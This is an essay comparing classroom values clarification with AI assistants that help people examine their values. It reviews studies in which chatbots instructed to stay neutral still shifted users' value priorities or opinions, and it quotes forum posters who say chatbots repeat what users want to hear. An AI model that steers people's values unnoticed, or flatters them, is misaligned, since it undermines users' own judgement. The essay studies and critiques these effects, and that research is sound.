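# AI systems that help people work out their own values, and what values clarification in schools shows about neutral guidance

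## Values clarification and the AI assistants that resemble it

Values clarification is a method of moral education in which teachers help students work out their own values without telling them which values to hold. The American educator Louis Raths and two of his students, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon, presented it in the 1966 book *Values and Teaching*. It became the fashionable approach to moral education in the United States during the 1970s, but schools had abandoned it by the early 1980s.

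AI systems have since begun to do a similar job. Someone unsure whether to move cities for work, or what they owe a parent, can describe the problem to a chatbot and get back questions, considerations or a summary of what they seem to care about. A *value-eliciting assistant* is an AI system that helps users state, examine or rank their own values. Designers often want such a system to be *non-directive*, meaning that it recommends no answer and leaves the decision to the user. Teachers who used values clarification also wanted to be non-directive.

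### Origins of the classroom method

Carl Rogers, a founder of humanistic psychology, supplied much of the method's rationale. As Dabdoub recounts in *Brief history of Values Clarification* (2021), Rogers thought that small children know what they like and, to a large extent, what is good for them. They show their values in their behaviour, without any theory behind them. As they grow up, they add values from schools, churches, governments and friends, such as the belief that making money is good or that disobedience is bad. Rogers called these added values "introjected". People usually adopt them to win love or acceptance, and their own experience may contradict them.

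Rogers thought that taking over values from others harms people in two ways. Their values conflict because the sources disagree. And because they never tested these values, they lose confidence in their own judgement and either cling rigidly to what society approves or cannot say what matters to them. In therapy, Rogers tried to restore clients' habit of basing their values on their own feelings, thoughts and experience. The theory assumes that people can find something sound beneath the values they took over.

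Values clarification also drew on the philosopher John Dewey, probably before it drew on Rogers. Taffee's 1976 dissertation, *Values Clarification Ten Years Later*, traces Raths's thinking to Dewey, whose ideas Raths was already using in 1940. Dewey had pointed out that "to value" can mean to prize something or to appraise it, and he wanted people to do both and then act on the result. Rogers's influence is easiest to see from 1968 on, when Howard Kirschenbaum, a younger colleague of Simon and Harmin, began using one of Rogers's essays in training workshops and gave feelings a larger place in the method.

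American schools had their own reasons to want something like values clarification. According to Dabdoub, many teachers from the mid-twentieth century on avoided moral topics for fear of trouble with parents and school directors. One retired teacher remembered suggesting that younger colleagues at least teach honesty, kindness and responsibility. They replied that even this would be "imposing our values" on the children. Kirschenbaum and his co-authors later attributed their own caution to the political indoctrination that had led to the horrors of the Second World War.

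Yet teachers also worried about students who seemed to have no direction. Raths had noticed young people who were apathetic or flighty, or who conformed or dissented too much. Kirschenbaum (2013) writes in *Re-introducing values clarification to the helping professions* that Raths believed they became more purposeful when someone asked them to reflect on their goals. Telling them what to value did not seem to work. Harmin and Simon (1967) argued in their article *Values and Teaching* that a child who is told to be kind to the weak also sees his country use force abroad and businesses profit from pollution. They concluded that he needs practice in sorting out the conflict for himself. The 1966 book of the same title accordingly prescribed no values, though it set seven tests of choosing, prizing and acting that something had to pass to count as a value.

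### A typical exercise, and how the method spread

The "value continuum", which Harmin and Simon describe in detail, gives a fair idea of a lesson. The teacher or the class picks a controversial issue, such as censorship, birth control or racial segregation in the lunchroom. The teacher draws a horizontal line on the board and writes an extreme position at each end. For military service, one end might be a person who would rather go to jail than have anything to do with the draft, and the other a person who would lie about his age to enlist early. Students then think of positions in between and place each one on the line by comparing it with those already there. The teacher doesn't say which position is right. Harmin and Simon liked the exercise because it showed students alternatives before a heated discussion could close their minds, and because it protected teachers from being accused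 of pushing their own views. They also hoped it would restrain the teacher's "ever-present instinct to moralize".

Exercises like this one made the method easy to pass on. In 1972 Simon, Leland Howe and Kirschenbaum published a handbook of them. According to *Professional Books in Education and Psychology*, a list of Kirschenbaum's works on his own website, the handbook contains 79 activities and almost 2,000 examples, and has over 600,000 copies in print. The 1966 book sold nearly half a million copies, and Dabdoub counts more than forty books on the method. Kirschenbaum himself gave hundreds of talks and workshops on five continents. The German educationist Mauermann cites an estimate from 1974 that hundreds and perhaps thousands of teacher-training seminars were already teaching the method. Taffee reports that by 1976 it had reached social workers, religious educators and leaders of youth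 organizations. The method undoubtedly spread widely, but several of these figures come from Kirschenbaum, who also directed a network of trainers, and book sales are weak evidence of what happened in the classroom.

Teachers had practical reasons to take up values clarification. They needed no preparation in ethics, plenty of ready-made material was on sale, and state grants covered part of the cost. Dabdoub also reports a more principled explanation, that the method treated children as people who could reason about what is worthwhile. Many of the exercises outlived the movement. Kirschenbaum notes that ranking tasks, continuums and unfinished sentences became standard tools for counsellors and therapists. Acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy, includes values clarification as a major component.

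### Three kinds of value-eliciting assistant

The most common kind is a general-purpose chatbot that a user asks for life advice. It has no instruction to withhold an opinion on the particular question. It may ask what matters to the user, set out both sides or recommend something. How much it helps the user examine their own values depends on the model and on how the user words the question.

A chatbot instructed to act as a thinking partner is closer to the values clarification teacher. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompt, instructing them to help a reader reason through a dilemma, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". They named no values in the prompt and told the models not to argue for any. Other researchers have built whole systems for this role. One of these, Reflecti-Mate,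 uses adaptive questions to help people think about personal decisions and gives no directive advice.

A profile-writing system questions the user, or reads their past choices and conversations, and writes a list or ranking of their values, which the user may be able to correct. This profile can then guide later answers or let another system act on the user's behalf. A mistake in the profile lasts longer than a badly chosen question in a conversation, because the system may keep treating the profile as the user's own view.

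Only rough estimates exist of how often people use chatbots for moral and existential questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the most detailed count. Anthropic's researchers sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, the user wanted to know what they should do in their own life. Health made up 27 per cent of such conversations, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. Ethics and spirituality were two of the five categories that made up the remaining 24 per cent, so together they account for at most about 1.4 per cent of the 639,000 conversations.

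That figure understates how often values are at stake. The researchers classified each conversation by its main topic, so a person torn between a promotion and a partner would count under careers or relationships. They also left out requests for opinions in general terms, which would exclude a question such as whether eating meat is wrong. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT use different categories. Euronews (2025) reported that just under 2 per cent of messages concerned companionship or social-emotional issues, while 11 per cent fell into a looser category of personal reflection, exploration and play.

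*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) draws on about 5,400 Reddit posts from eleven forums on AI companions, mental health, religion and related subjects. One Buddhist with no acceptable teacher nearby defended asking a chatbot to translate the Heart Sutra. A Christian worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God, because its answers helped. Many Muslim and Christian posters distrusted chatbots on religious matters, and several complained that the systems repeat what the user wants to hear. The researchers chose the forums for their subjects, so the posts illustrate these uses but don't show how common they are.

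### What "value" means

Raths and his colleagues used the word "value" strictly. To them, a wish or an opinion was not yet a value, and by their tests most people had few values. Psychologists who measure values use the word more loosely, for goals that matter to a person across many situations. In this sense, everyone holds these values to some degree, but people differ in which they put first. A person's *value priorities* are the relative weights they give to different values at a given moment.

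The best-known map of these goals is the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His refined theory has nineteen values, which he arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values go together easily, so that a person who prizes one tends to prize the other. Values on opposite sides pull against each other. Schwartz gathers them into four higher-order groups:

| Group | Typical values | Opposite group | Focus |
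|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, fairness, concern for nature | Self-enhancement | Social |

To measure priorities, researchers show people short portraits of someone who holds a given value and ask how similar they are to that person, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then subtract each person's average rating from the scores. A person who answers 5 throughout and a person who answers 3 throughout have the same priorities, namely none in particular. Rahman and colleagues combined the adjusted scores into a single measure:

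personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The weights 4 and 3 reflect the number of portraits for each group in the short form they used. A score of zero means personal and social values weigh equally, and a positive score means personal values weigh more. Because the scores are relative, a person's focus can become more personal when success comes to matter more to them, without their caring any less about other people.

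### Three senses of neutrality

People who call guidance neutral may mean different things. *Neutrality of content* means that the guide states no view on which values are right. *Neutrality of procedure* means that the questions, the options and the attention given do not favour some values over others. *Neutrality of effect* means that the guidance does not systematically move the person's values in any direction.

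A guide can take no position on values and still direct attention to some considerations over others. Creative Computing's *What Do You Value?* (1976), a one-page worksheet much like the handbook exercises, has the student list twenty things they love to do and says there are no right or wrong answers. The student then marks which items cost more than five dollars, which involve risk, which a parent might have listed at the same age and which they prefer to do alone, among other things. The student does not mark whether an activity helps or harms anyone else. The worksheet therefore directs attention to cost, risk and independence from parents, and away from effects on other people. Only measuring students' values before and after could show whether they changed as a result.

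Rahman and colleagues measured this with their thinking partner. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas between personal interests and obligations to others, and fill in a values questionnaire after each one. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with one of the three chatbots, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbot users shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the summary readers, or between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The shift was similar for all three chatbots. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

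The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be neutral in content, but the conversations still briefly shifted participants towards a personal focus. The experiment does not establish why. The chatbots may have dwelt more on personal considerations, which would mean their procedure was not neutral. But the conversations also took several minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time spent on the dilemma may explain part of the shift. Whether an effect counts as neutral also depends on the comparison. People who read the summary also shifted slightly towards a personal focus, so a chatbot that produced the same shift would be neutral compared with that group but not compared with participants' own starting point.

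In which of these senses can guidance about a person's own values be neutral, and how should an assistant work if its guidance cannot be neutral? Teachers and AI designers face this problem at the same points: the questions the guide asks, how it responds, what it records as a value, the values it brings, and whether it accepts any answer the person reaches.

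## Asking questions and raising considerations

When a person is deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city, one guide might ask what the job would do for their career, how long they have wanted a change and whether they would regret turning it down. Another might ask how their partner feels about moving, who would visit their parents and which friends they would lose. Neither guide recommends anything, but the first conversation is almost entirely about the person's own prospects and the second about other people.

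Guides steer in this way whenever they decide which questions to ask, which answers to offer and how long to stay with each. They can't avoid these decisions, because no dilemma has a complete list of considerations that a guide could read out. Giving both sides the same number of points doesn't solve the problem, because three vague points about family life can count for less than three concrete ones about salary, and somebody still has to decide what the two sides are. A guide could leave the person to supply all the considerations, but people often want guidance because they suspect they have overlooked something.

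### Exercises that limited the answers

Values clarification teachers made many of these decisions before the lesson began, when they picked an exercise. In four of the standard ones, they settled a good deal in advance:

| Exercise | What students do | What the teacher settles beforehand | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick one of two alternatives, often by walking to one side of the room | Both alternatives | The whole class |
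| Rank order | Put three or four options in order of preference | All the options | Classmates, when students read out their rankings |
| Value continuum | Take a position on a line between two extremes | The extremes, and often the issue | The whole class |
| Public voting | Raise a hand, or turn a thumb down, when the teacher asks "How many of you…?" | The questions | The whole class |

Suppose a teacher asks students to walk to one side of the room if they would rather be rich and to the other if they would rather be famous. A student who would rather be useful still has to pick a side, and will appear to prefer money or fame. Rankings have a similar weakness. A student who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above courage may care a great deal about all three or hardly at all about any of them.

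The continuum gives students more room, because they fill in the positions between the extremes themselves. But the extremes still determine what the disagreement is about. The line for military service described earlier, with the draft resister at one end and the underage volunteer at the other, measures eagerness to serve. A student who would fight in one war but not another has no obvious place on it.

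A defender could reply that the limits are useful. Someone who has never thought about money may notice a preference only when pushed to choose, and can explain in the discussion afterwards why neither answer fitted. Students could also decline to answer. Joel Goodman, a trainer whom Taffee interviewed, listed the right to pass among the method's guidelines. This defence works if the discussion takes place and the teacher uses the forced answer to start it. It is weaker if the teacher runs through twenty votes in ten minutes.

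Teachers also influenced students by their choice of topics. One of the oldest tools was the "values sheet", a short, provocative passage followed by questions about what the student thinks, feels or would do. Raths and his co-authors suggested ten topics for these sheets, including money, friendship, religion, politics and work. In practice the questions became narrower. Harmin told Taffee that he and his colleagues had for a while concentrated on personal problems, such as what to do with one's life and how to relate to others. Raths had to remind them firmly that students should also think about racial prejudice, poverty and war.

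Alan Lockwood objected in 1975 that values clarification dealt mainly with personal value problems and neglected those that arise between people. The lessons could give students much more practice in thinking about their own lives than about poverty, even if no teacher said their own lives mattered more. The method did little to prevent this. Craig, in *Some problems with values clarification*, described it as a series of practical exercises with hardly any theory behind them, and without a theory a teacher has little basis for deciding which questions a class has been missing.

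As a remedy, Goodman wanted teachers to find out at the start of the year which values questions interested their students, and to let students ask some of the questions as well as answer them. This would have given students control over part of the agenda, though it would also have left out whatever they didn't think to raise.

### Stewart's criticism and the replies to it

John Stewart, who favoured a rival approach based on stages of moral development, attacked the exercises in the education journal *Phi Delta Kappan* in June 1975. He found many of the questions trivial, but Taffee quotes him as saying it was "considerably more important" that the method relied on peer pressure and had "a tendency toward coercion to the mean". Stewart acknowledged that the method's creators praised individuality and warned against peer pressure. But he objected that students repeatedly had to state their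 positions in public, and that sensitive teenagers, and even some adults, would adjust what they said to the judgement of the people watching.

The limited choice of answers makes this worse. Teachers often illustrated the ends of a continuum with people few students would want to resemble, so the middle was the safest place to stand even before students saw where their classmates stood. In a show of hands, a hesitant student can also wait to see how the others vote.

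In a position paper published in defence the same year, Simon, Kirschenbaum, Harmin and Howe stated that, under their method, choosing freely is better than yielding passively to authority or peer pressure. Stewart had already granted that this was their aim, but he doubted that a public vote was a good way to achieve it.

Taffee, a former student of Simon's who supported the method, had a better answer. He pointed out that no form of values education will get rid of peer pressure. A class that regularly asks whether its choices are free can at least talk about the pressure openly and perhaps reduce it. That is a good reason to discuss peer pressure in class, but it doesn't justify asking for a show of hands when students could write their answers down first.

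Some of the method's leaders had already moved in Stewart's direction. The 1966 theory made willingness to affirm something publicly one of the tests of a value. By 1973 Kirschenbaum preferred the term "appropriate sharing" because "affirmation" sounded rigid to him, and he accepted that people sometimes have good reason to keep a value private. Stewart did not want to discard the exercises, and told Taffee that someone should work out which ones suited children at each stage of development. Few researchers tested how often students changed their answers because classmates were watching, so the size of the problem remained a matter of opinion.

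A private conversation with a chatbot removes Stewart's main worry, because no classmates are present. But the chatbot still chooses which questions to ask and which considerations to raise. These choices are harder to inspect than a worksheet, which parents or a school board could read before the lesson, because the chatbot composes its questions during the conversation.

### An experiment with chatbots that could not recommend

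The thinking-partner experiment by Rahman and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether a chatbot can change people's priorities without recommending anything. They preregistered their questions and outcome measures, and randomly assigned the 200 participants to four groups of 50. Three groups talked to a chatbot (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash) that was instructed not to recommend anything, and the fourth read the fixed text.

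Each participant advised three strangers, whose dilemmas the researchers had adapted from real Reddit posts. One person had to choose between a senior, better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that they and their partner both liked. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old who paid half the rent and did most of the care for a disabled sibling had signed a lease two hours away, just as the family's finances were getting worse. The researchers chose these cases because a reasonable adviser could recommend either option. They varied the order so that each dilemma came first, second and third about equally often within every group.

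Every conversation about the second dilemma began with the same message asking for "the main things worth weighing here", which participants could send but not edit. The researchers scripted it so that the chatbot couldn't simply agree with a participant's first inclination. The script also meant that the chatbot set out the considerations before the participant had written anything of their own. Participants then typed what they liked until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

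The comparison group saw a passage of about 350 words under the same "Thinking partner" label. The researchers had the three models restate the considerations already in the dilemma, then merged the results. Everyone then wrote their advice and filled in the values questionnaire. They rated 19 portraits after each dilemma and never saw the same portrait twice.

The personal-focus score is easier to follow with numbers. Take a participant whose average ratings are 4.5 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.0 for conservation and 5.0 for self-transcendence. Their score is

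(4 × 4.5 + 3 × 3.5) / 7 − (4.0 + 5.0) / 2 = 4.07 − 4.50 = −0.43

so social values weigh somewhat more for them than personal ones. All four groups began the experiment on this side of zero, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. Subtracting the participant's overall average first would not alter the score, because the same amount comes off both halves of the formula.

To estimate the effect of a chatbot, the researchers compared changes rather than levels:

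effect = (chatbot users' score after the chat − their score before it) − (readers' score after the text − their score before it)

If chatbot users rose by 0.54 points, for example, and readers by 0.11, the effect would be 0.43. Subtracting the readers' change removes the influence of anything that would have moved both groups, such as thinking about a second dilemma or answering a second questionnaire.

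The estimated effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing by 0.84, the standard deviation of the scores before the chat, gives standardized effects (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. All three remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. ChatGPT's effect is equivalent to the average user rating all three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changing no other ratings. That would bring the participant in the example above from −0.43 to zero.

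### What changed and what did not

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. After each participant's overall average was subtracted, chatbot users' ratings for this group rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the readers' ratings. Self-transcendence, which covers care for others and fairness, fell on the same adjusted measure, but its raw ratings hardly changed. The adjusted score fell because chatbot users' ratings rose overall, while their ratings for self-transcendence rose less. So the conversations seem to have made success more important to people without making them care noticeably less about others.

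By the third dilemma, the estimated effects ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none differed reliably from zero. The chatbot users' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points since the conversation. The readers' scores had risen by another 0.11, which accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing of the gap. All four groups finished the session with a somewhat more personal focus than they had at the start.

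The chatbots pushed people in a common direction without making them alike. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each participant's pattern of values lay from their group's average. They found no sign that people's rankings had converged, and immediately after the conversations the rankings were, if anything, slightly more varied than before. The advice people wrote did not become more uniform either. By the third dilemma, however, chatbot users had become more similar, compared with readers, in how sharply they separated the values they rated highest from those they rated lowest.

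A researcher who checked only whether users of the same chatbot ended up with the same opinions would have missed this influence.

A company that relied on user satisfaction scores to check whether its assistant was neutral would have had no warning here either. Participants rated their chatbot on seven measures, including the quality of its replies, its likeability and how far they trusted it morally, and all three chatbots scored well. Together the seven ratings explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far people moved, which is no more than chance could produce in a group this size. With 150 chatbot users, though, the study could have missed a modest link.

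### Did the choice of considerations cause the shift?

Each chatbot gave different users very similar replies about the same dilemma, even though the users' messages varied much more. On a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 is the maximum, the replies averaged almost 0.9 and the users' messages about 0.5. Some of this gap may arise because longer texts on one subject tend to resemble each other, but a user who typed something unusual evidently did not change the conversation very much.

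Participants also used material from the chat in their advice. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the replies that person had received, and with the replies the same chatbot had given another participant about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words and more meaning with the person's own chat. The longest shared run averaged under two content words, so people were picking up ideas and vocabulary rather than copying sentences. However, those who picked up more did not shift more in their values.

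The comparison with the readers is weak because the chatbot users had a live exchange and may also have seen different considerations. The researchers limited the fixed text to points already in the dilemma, but the chatbots could introduce new ones. The researchers did not report how much space the chatbots devoted to career, family or anything else, so we can't tell whether the chatbots emphasized personal interests or whether users drew that emphasis from a balanced conversation.

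Time is another possible explanation. The second dilemma took chatbot users 12 to 14 minutes and readers about 9, a typical difference of 3.7 minutes. Perhaps people rate achievement more highly after thinking longer about a stranger's career. People who received more words from their chatbot did not move further, which is mild evidence against exposure to AI text as the cause but doesn't rule out the extra thinking. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the exchange from that of the time it took, and they call for comparison groups that spend equally long on the task.

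Earlier work gives some reason to think that interaction itself can influence what people think. In a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, an AI writing assistant with a built-in bias moved people's attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text. That assistant promoted a position, though, which the thinking partners were instructed not to do.

The agreement between the three chatbots is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared all three with the same 50 readers. If those readers' scores happened to rise unusually little at the second dilemma, all three effects would come out too large. The chatbot users' own scores later fell in all three groups, which is reassuring because that fall doesn't depend on the readers.

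It is uncertain how far the result extends to ordinary use. Participants were advising strangers, and people who advise others tend to think more about ideals and less about practicalities than people who face the decision themselves. Someone whose own job is at stake may have firmer priorities and be influenced less. They may also talk for longer, reveal more and come back the next day, which could make the effect larger or more lasting. The participants were all American. Every dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others, so the study provides little evidence about other conflicts, such as between tradition and fairness.

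The three companies have since replaced the models in the experiment with newer ones. The shift appeared in models from all three, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one version, but newer models may choose different considerations, and the experiment needs repeating. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the common direction reflects a Western, individualist slant that other researchers have found in the models' own outputs, but their experiment did not test this.

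The study does establish the narrower point that people's priorities shifted even when the researchers gave three different models a carefully written instruction never to recommend anything.

### A neutral chatbot on defence spending

Rahman and colleagues claim that a chatbot with a neutral prompt can change preferences, citing one earlier study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Wise and colleagues asked 336 Americans to rate on an eight-point scale whether the United States should cut or raise defence spending. The participants then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and gave a second rating. The researchers instructed one chatbot to argue for cuts, another to argue for increases, and the third to "remain neutral", avoid persuading the user and ask balanced questions.

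The average rating fell by 0.25 points among the neutral chatbot's 123 users. It fell by 0.44 points among users of the chatbot that argued for cuts, and rose by 0.18 among users of the one that argued for increases. The neutral group's results differed reliably from those of the increases group, but not from those of the cuts group. Taken at face value, these results mean that the neutral chatbot moved people towards cuts, a little more than half as far as the chatbot that argued for them.

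The quotations from participants suggest how that could happen. Many of the neutral chatbot's users ended up weighing the military against schools and health care, so the conversations apparently often turned to what else the money could buy. One conservative who lowered their rating from 7 to 5 explained that it was important to consider education and public health. If the chatbot had asked as many questions about foreign threats, and still made no recommendation, the discussion could have been just as balanced in form and might well have moved people the other way.

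The study is weak evidence, however, that neutral prompts influence people. The fall in the neutral group had a p-value of 0.007, which missed the 0.005 threshold that Wise and colleagues had set to account for multiple tests. They had no group that gave two ratings without talking to a chatbot in between, so some of the change may come from people reconsidering on their own. More than a third of the 514 people they recruited did not finish the study.

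The average fall of a quarter of a point is also hard to reconcile with the breakdown by political group, in which 24 users of the neutral chatbot raised their rating and 17 lowered it. The study's finding about the chatbots that argued for a side is firmer than the claim about neutral prompts, which needs better evidence.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, included a group who talked to no AI model. It found that even a model without instructions to persuade shifted opinions relative to that group. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a persuasive chatbot changed moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. Those neutral chats were about unrelated subjects. They show that talking to a chatbot for five minutes need not alter a person's moral views, but they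 provide little evidence about the effects of a chatbot that helps someone think through the question at issue.

### The effect of being asked at all

Even a balanced set of questions might change people's priorities, because thinking about one's values may be enough to alter them. Social psychologists' explanation is that most people agree that honesty or equality is important but have seldom had to say why. When an experimenter asks for reasons, people have to construct some on the spot, and may then decide the value is more or less important than they had assumed. Rahman and colleagues rely on research into this kind of introspection, published by Bernard, Maio and Olson in 2003, when they write that asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report.

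They also cite a 2022 review by Russo and colleagues of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. The effects were small to medium, and one half-hour session still had a detectable effect four weeks later. But the experimenters chose which values to work on, then asked participants to analyse the reasons for a named value, reminded them of it or made them dissatisfied with their current priorities. Such studies show that reported priorities can move quickly, but not that an open question such as "What matters to you here?" would have the same effect.

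Rahman and colleagues make the stronger claim that simply being asked about values can change them. They cite a 2025 paper by Sadek and two co-authors, which is mainly about a framework for designing conversational agents. The claim is plausible, but this paper is weak support for it.

The readers never had a conversation with an AI model, yet their personal focus rose gradually from one dilemma to the next. This may be because they wrote advice and answered questions about values three times within half an hour. The short AI text or chance may also have played a part, since no group in the experiment filled in the questionnaires without working on the dilemmas.

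If asking about values does change people's priorities, neutrality of effect is harder to measure, because the questionnaire used to record those priorities also consists of questions about values. Researchers can partly get around this by giving two groups the same questionnaire but different guidance, as Rahman and colleagues did, and comparing how far each group's priorities move. It is much harder to find out what a person's priorities would have been if nobody had asked.

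## Responding to what the person says

Suppose someone tells a guide, "I'm going to take the job, even though my mother will be on her own." The guide has to reply somehow, and most replies do at least one of four things:

| What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|
| Approves | "That sounds like a brave decision." |
| Adds evidence | "There's a direct train, so you could visit most weekends." |
| Reframes | "So you're finally putting yourself first." |
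| Gives a verdict | "You should go." |

Only the verdict is a recommendation, so a guide who avoids verdicts can fairly call the conversation non-directive. The other replies may still influence the person. Praise makes it more awkward to back out, mentioning the train makes leaving seem easier, and the reframing turns a question about the mother into one about self-respect. A guide who hoped the person would stay could praise their loyalty, bring up the mother's last fall and remark that they already sound uneasy about going.

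### The clarifying response

Raths and his co-authors wanted teachers to avoid all of this when a student said something about values. In the 1966 book they proposed the "clarifying response", a short reply that accepts what the student has said and asks a question about it. For example, a student might mention that the family is going to Washington for the weekend. Most teachers would say "That's nice", but the book suggests asking whether the student is glad to be going, which might lead the student to notice that they would rather do something else. Other stock questions were whether the student had considered any alternatives, whether the choice was really their own and whether they ever did anything about the idea.

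The teacher was supposed to avoid moralizing, criticizing or hinting that an answer was good, and to let the student decline to answer. After two or three exchanges, the teacher would end the conversation with a noncommittal remark and leave the student to think. Accepting an answer did not mean agreeing with it, so a teacher could accept that a student wanted to be rich without endorsing the ambition.

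Students had to work out this distinction for themselves, and the teacher's habits could easily mislead them. "Have you considered any alternatives?" is a neutral question if the teacher asks it of everyone, but it expresses doubt if the teacher asks it when a student plans to leave school and not when a student plans to go to college. The book also advised teachers not to respond to every remark, but to look out for those that revealed something like a goal, an attitude or a worry. No teacher could have responded to everything, but this advice left each teacher to decide, many times a day, whose remarks deserved interest.

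Recordings of ordinary lessons suggest that teachers find it hard to stop evaluating answers. The sociologist Hugh Mehan filmed a primary-school class in San Diego in the mid-1970s and found that, in much of the talk, the teacher asked something, a pupil answered, and the teacher evaluated the answer. When a pupil got something wrong, the teacher often prompted or asked again. Children who are used to this may hear a second question as a sign that their first answer was wrong, even if the teacher means it as an invitation to think. Most questions in the lessons Mehan recorded had right answers, so the recordings are only indirect evidence about values clarification. The example exchanges in the method's own books are even weaker evidence of what teachers said, because the authors chose them to illustrate good practice.

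### Selective encouragement in Rogers's own therapy

Carl Rogers, whose ideas influenced the method, set an even stricter standard for therapists. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (1946), he asked them to create a permissive atmosphere in which clients could express any attitude, however unconventional or contradictory. Therapists could limit what clients did but not what they felt. He also asked them to avoid advice, persuasion, interpretation and even reassurance, which ruled out much ordinary approval as well as verdicts.

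Behavioural psychologists doubted that anyone could respond so evenly. In a series of laboratory studies in the 1950s and 1960s, an experimenter would murmur "mm-hm" whenever a volunteer said a certain kind of thing, and the volunteer would often begin to say it more. Eelen, Depreeuw and Van den Bergh (2018), in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, a translation of a 1989 chapter, recall that psychologists immediately used these results to argue that Rogerian therapy was directive too. The three were behaviour therapists themselves and sympathized with the argument, but they admit that the studies often look naive in hindsight, because the experimenters decided in advance what would count as a reward without considering who was giving it, to whom or in what setting.

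Caracena (1963), in *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy*, studied 72 recorded early interviews from real therapy. Clients expressed more dependency when their therapists took up their dependent remarks. In most conversations, people tend to say more about whatever their listener seems interested in, so a therapist who never gives an opinion still helps to decide what the client talks about.

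In 1966 Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, tested whether Rogers followed his own rule. If Rogers accepted everything equally, his warmth should not have depended on what the client had just said. Truax took forty short excerpts from recordings of one long and successful case, each containing a remark by Rogers, the client's next statement and Rogers's reply. Clinical psychologists rated Rogers for empathy, warmth and directiveness, and rated the client's statements on nine characteristics.

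Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine characteristics. He was more favourable when the client showed insight, drew distinctions among their own feelings, spoke unambiguously, concentrated on their problems or talked in a style similar to his own. Over the course of the therapy, the client changed significantly on four of these five. Of the four characteristics that Rogers did not respond to selectively, three showed no significant change. The results for seven of the nine characteristics therefore fitted the hypothesis that Rogers was rewarding some kinds of talk and so producing more of them.

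This is striking evidence that Rogers's acceptance was not unconditional, but much weaker evidence that his encouragement caused the client to change. Truax studied one client, and successful therapy may well produce more insight however the therapist reacts. Clear statements are also easier to understand, so Rogers may have sounded more empathic simply because he had grasped what the client meant. With forty excerpts and nine characteristics, a few of the correlations could easily be quite different in another case.

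Truax's result has only a limited bearing on values, because Rogers was encouraging the client to talk in certain ways, and none of the five characteristics is a preference for, say, career over family or tradition over independence. A guide can reward clear thinking about a choice without favouring either option. Similarity of style is more worrying, because a client who learns to talk like the therapist may also learn to think that the therapist's favourite subjects are the important ones, though Truax did not test whether that happened.

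According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, Rogers conceded that nobody can be totally non-directive. Eelen and colleagues go further and call every therapist a manipulator, including the client-centred therapist who reflects a client's feelings in the hope of taking the client deeper. By this standard, though, anyone who does anything for a reason is manipulating, and the word no longer distinguishes a therapist who wants a client to think harder from one who wants the client to leave a marriage. Their more useful point is that clients influence therapists too. Clients also reward therapists by thanking them, making progress or coming back, and therapists presumably learn from this. AI companies do something similar in a formal way when they use people's ratings of replies to train their models.

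### A chatbot with no position to defend

In *The AI's Poker Face*, the spoken-conversation experiment mentioned in the previous section, Ilia Frantzi and three colleagues tested how a chatbot's replies affect people's opinions. They asked 616 British adults, balanced by sex and political affiliation, how far feminism had gone, on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). They also asked about social media and climate change to make the study's purpose less obvious.

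The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. In three of them, the participant had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told one version of the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and another to maintain that it had gone too far, in both cases only if the position was tenable. They did not tell either version to persuade. The third version had no assigned position, only general instructions about the topic, the length of its replies and keeping the conversation going. People in the fourth condition recorded a short statement of their views instead of talking to a model. Everyone then answered the question about feminism again.

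To compare the conditions, the researchers fitted a regression with this form:

opinion after = a + b × opinion before + c × condition + d × (condition × opinion before)

Here *c* is the shift associated with a conversation, relative to recording a statement, and *d* is how much that shift depends on where the person started. The model with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had "not" gone "far enough". The version that argued for this view moved them 0.96 points in the same direction, and the version that argued feminism had gone too far moved them 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position therefore moved people about as far as the model arguing that feminism had gone too far, but in the opposite direction.

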